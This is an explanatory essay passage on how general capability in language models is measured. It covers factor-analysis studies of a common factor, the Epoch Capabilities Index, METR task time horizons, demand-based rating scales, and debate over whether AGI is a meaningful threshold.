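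Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample, 591 models. They expected their 12 tests to measure four separate abilities from the CHC theory of human intelligence, but the scores didn't fit that division. They found one general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to language models' test scores. The first component, the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most, was close to an average of all the tests. They also used the components to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from the scores of models weaker than GPT-3.5.

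*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also confirmed a general factor among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found an especially strong general factor in a much smaller sample.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 33% (one of three correlated factors) |
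| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a figure of almost 70 percent, though its data had up to three components stronger than chance would produce.

Most of these figures are well above the human one, but this doesn't mean models are more "general" than people. The studies used different statistical methods, and the choice of tests affects the result. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from one collection of exam questions, MMLU. The three tests of specialized knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, which is close to counting one test three times. None of the 12 tested spatial ability, a standard part of human intelligence tests. Long tests also give steadier scores, and the median test had about 300 questions, more than a person could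 answer without getting tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63.

A strong common factor can also coexist with failures that would be strange in a person. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for AI. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes already known to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as a picture, and 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text. People's scores did not differ significantly between pictures and text.

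Factor studies also can't detect an ability that every model in the sample lacks, because the models' scores don't differ on it. And they don't include narrow systems such as AlphaFold or Deep Blue, which would weaken the correlations. The common factor therefore describes how recent language models perform on written tests and may not hold for AI in general.

### Size, training data and time

Even within that group, a common factor doesn't have to come from a common ability. Here are four invented models, two small and two large.

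| Model | Mathematics | History |
|---|---|---|
| Small A | 30 | 40 |
| Small B | 40 | 30 |
| Large A | 80 | 90 |
| Large B | 90 | 80 |

In a comparison of two small and two large models, the model of each size that is better at mathematics is worse at history. Across all four models, however, the two scores correlate at 0.92, and a single factor, size, explains 96 percent of the variance. If larger models are better at everything, scores on unrelated abilities will correlate across models of different sizes.

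Model size clearly contributes to the real results. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each model family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. In Ilić and Gignac's more varied sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with parameter count, which corresponds to about 29 percent of its variance.

The Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. Across 19 reasoning tasks, removing the effect of parameter count lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Most of the correlation remained, so this result only partly supports the argument. However, parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because models also differ in how much text they train on.

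Kearns also built a statistical model that includes size and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and test scores. In a standard analysis, one factor had accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks share, but in the new model the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave nearly the same split, so the curve seems to have made most of the difference, although Kearns presents the result as an improvement that comes from handling size properly. The number of factors researchers find can therefore depend on how they convert percentage scores into ability.

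Training data is another possible cause. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks. A model trained on more and better text may improve at law and chemistry together, although the two subjects have little in common.

Release dates have a similar effect, because later models are better at most things. Krakauer estimated the trend in each test's scores over time and subtracted it. The first component's share then fell from 90 to 77 percent, so progress over time explains some, but far from all, of the common factor.

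The rise and fall in Krakauer's title is less certain. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialization, as developers began to use different designs and tune their models for tasks such as coding. But these are very small samples, and the average score rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods. When models' scores bunch near the top of a test, a general factor can explain less of the variance even if no developer has specialized. A statistical check also failed to confirm a second factor in any period where Krakauer could apply it.

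Krakauer also reports that after removing the common factor, most of the remaining correlations between tests are negative, and reads this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. The arithmetic alone would produce much of this pattern. If five tests contribute equally to a factor, each model's remaining scores must sum to zero after the factor is removed, so the remaining correlations average about −0.25, close to Krakauer's −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more interesting evidence: competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding.

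Psychologists disagree in the same way about *g*. Some think it reflects a real capacity, such as mental speed, while others think it only summarizes many overlapping skills. As Ruan and colleagues showed, a summary can be useful for prediction even if it doesn't cause anything. It also doesn't imply a cumulative order, since two models with the same overall score may have passed different tests.

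### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Even if one factor accounts for most differences between models, an average of test percentages is a poor way to measure it. A score of 60 percent on a hard test may require more ability than 90 percent on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, deals with this by putting models and tests on the same scale. It treats a model's score as an S-shaped function of the difference between the model's capability $C$ and the test's difficulty $D$:

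$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}.$$

The number $a$ measures how sharply the test separates models. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. The next table uses real ECI values for four models and two invented tests, both with $a = 0.2$.

| Model | ECI | Expected score, difficulty 150 | Expected score, difficulty 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 125.8 | 1% | Almost 0% |
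| o1 (2024) | 142.3 | 18% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 150 | 50% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 167 | 97% | 35% |

The easier test separates o1 from GPT-5 well but leaves little room for later models to score higher than Astra. The harder test would be useful for comparing Astra with its successors, though it barely distinguishes the first three models.

Epoch AI starts with the known scores and estimates the model capabilities and test difficulties that fit them best. It can compare two models scored on different tests if other models were scored on both. The index can therefore continue after a test saturates, as long as some models have been scored on both the old test and its replacement.

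The first three ECI values come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and Astra's comes from its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*. According to the first page, the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. In a later analysis with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024.

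In Stevens's terms, the ECI is meant to be an interval scale, like Celsius. On either test in the table, a gain of 10 points multiplies the odds of success by about 7.4, whatever the model's starting score. The zero is arbitrary, so although Astra's score of 167 is 11 percent higher than GPT-5's 150, this does not mean Astra is 11 percent more capable.

The equal steps also depend on the assumed curve. Someone could stretch the upper part of the scale, change the shape of the curve to compensate, and predict the same test scores. The models would stay in the same order, but the apparent speed of progress would change. Any claim that AI is improving faster in ECI points therefore depends partly on the choice of curve.

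The formula also gives each model a single number for capability. If a model is excellent at code and poor at images, the index will predict coding scores that are too low and image scores that are too high. Burnell and colleagues suggest using this kind of statistical model for the separate faculties in Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, which would keep the benefits of a common unit without assuming that one number is enough.

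### t-AGI and time horizons

Hours are easier to interpret than ECI points, which have no meaning outside the index. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed describing AI systems by how much time human experts get when competing with them. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as answering questions about a short passage, and a one-month AGI at tasks such as carrying out a large software project.

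The definition replaces a single threshold with a continuous scale, but testing it fully would take a lot of time from experts in most fields. It also still uses the word "most", which causes the same problem as in Google DeepMind's levels.

METR, a nonprofit organization that tests AI models, measures something narrower. Its testers estimate how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mainly in software, and then have AI agents attempt them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

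$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's 50 percent horizon, and $b$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms mean that each doubling of the task's length counts as one equal step.

A hypothetical model with a 60-minute horizon at a 50 percent success rate and $b = 0.6$ has a 77 percent chance of completing a 15-minute task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon. Its chance on a four-hour task, two doublings longer, is 23 percent. If the horizon were defined at an 80 percent success rate instead, it would be about 12 minutes for the same model.

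The gap can be even wider for real models. The leading model that Huxiu cites reaches 12 hours at 50 percent success and 70 minutes at 80 percent, and the same formula would give it only about five minutes at 95 percent. METR's headline figures are for 50 percent, which suits tasks where someone can check the result and try again. They are less informative about work such as paying invoices, where failing half the time would be unacceptable.

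| Model | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | At least 16 hours |

The first four values match METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026, before METR's March correction lowered recent models' results by up to 20 percent. The last two appear in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). In METR's January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer. The UK AI Security Institute found 4.2 months for the 80 percent horizon, and Anthropic gives roughly four months.

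METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and long tasks are scarce and expensive to create. If a suite had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, completing three would give a model a success rate of 60 percent on them, and completing two would give it 40 percent. A single lucky attempt could therefore decide whether the estimated horizon was above or below 16 hours. A result of "at least 16 hours" means that the model has reached the limit of the test, which can't measure how far past that limit the model could go.

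Time has a true zero and equal units, but ability measured in time may not. A model with a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon. Moving from one minute to two may require a small improvement, while moving from one month to two may require a new kind of memory, or nothing new if a long project is just a series of shorter ones.

The horizon also depends on the kind of task. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than horizons for software and reasoning tasks. At that ratio, a model with a one-hour horizon on software tasks may fail at unfamiliar computer-use tasks that take a person about a minute. Those figures are old, and agents have since become much better at using computers.

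The ECI and the time horizon seem to rise together. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points while the horizon doubled about six times, which is roughly four points per doubling. At that rate, Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 would imply a horizon of more than 60 hours. METR's current tasks can't test this, and two models are too few to establish a conversion rate. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking time horizons alongside private benchmarks and reports from AI researchers, because relying on several imperfect signals is safer than relying on one supposedly definitive metric.

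### Measuring what a task demands

The ECI estimates a test's difficulty from how models score on it, and METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Neither method explains why a task is hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each question by what it demands. Its 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, several areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A language model used written criteria to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales.

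A question about the orbit of an invented planet might be at level 4 for quantitative reasoning, level 2 for knowledge of natural science and level 0 for understanding other minds. Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on each scale by plotting its success rate against the level of demand and finding the level at which it succeeds half the time. The units of the resulting cognitive profile come from the tasks rather than from a comparison with other models or people, so adding a stronger model to the study doesn't change the other models' scores.

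The ratings also showed that some benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. One supposed test of logical reasoning, based on civil service exams, also required specialized knowledge and metacognition, so a low score could come from weakness in any of the three.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a program to predict from the 18 ratings whether a given model would answer a question correctly. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reports that the predictions were about 88 percent accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because always predicting success would be 80 percent accurate for a model that answers 80 percent of questions correctly. A more informative result is that the ratings predicted better than methods based on the wording of the questions, especially for tasks and benchmarks that the program hadn't seen during training.

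This is some of the best evidence that measured abilities can predict performance on new tasks, and the method behind it uses 18 scales instead of one. But the questions were mostly short, so the results don't show whether the method works for projects that take days. The ratings also depend on a language model's judgment, and the model may miss demands that it meets easily or doesn't recognize.

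### Does any threshold matter?

A continuous scale leaves open whether some point on it deserves special attention. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of capability will cause a sudden change in AI's impact. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was unmistakable and had immediate military consequences. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, some commentators declared AGI had arrived, but the economy continued as before.

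Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is the history of earlier technologies. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread in a similar way. Companies have to find uses for it, make it reliable, retrain staff and satisfy regulators, and a better model removes only some of these obstacles. They think people might recognize AGI as a turning point only long afterward, as historians did with the Industrial Revolution.

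Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks seem to reach the opposite conclusion in their 2026 *Nature* article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Their evidence includes language models passing Jones and Bergen's Turing test, reaching the gold medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and helping mathematicians prove theorems. They argue that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, and should judge machines by the same standard. They answer the objection that models still fail at many things by pointing out that every person does too, and that being unable to speak Mandarin didn't make Einstein less intelligent.

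That comparison works better for missing knowledge than for missing abilities. Einstein could have learned some Mandarin and remembered it the next day. A list of achievements can't show how many ordinary tasks a system fails, and a five-minute Turing test covers very few such tasks. The common factor in model scores supports the claim that language models have some breadth, but it can't show how much breadth counts as human-level.

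The two positions are compatible, because one is about ability and the other is about the effects of that ability. If human-level intelligence arrived by early 2026 without sudden economic change, that would support Kapoor and Narayanan's position. People who accept both positions would conclude that human-level intelligence was a real threshold but that crossing it mattered less than almost everyone had expected.

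The argument from history is weaker for an AI that can do the work of introducing AI into companies. Electric motors couldn't redesign factories, but a capable agent might rewrite a company's software or train its staff. It still couldn't make a regulator decide faster or gather years of safety data in a week. A narrower threshold may also matter even if no general one does. An AI that can break into well-defended computer networks is dangerous as soon as someone misuses it, even if no company has reorganized to use it.

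Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise any plans that assume slow progress if AI passes either of two thresholds: completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both thresholds describe particular kinds of work, so a system could pass them while remaining far below human level at other things. The research threshold is the hardest test of Kapoor and Narayanan's view, because AI companies can use their own systems for research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt them.
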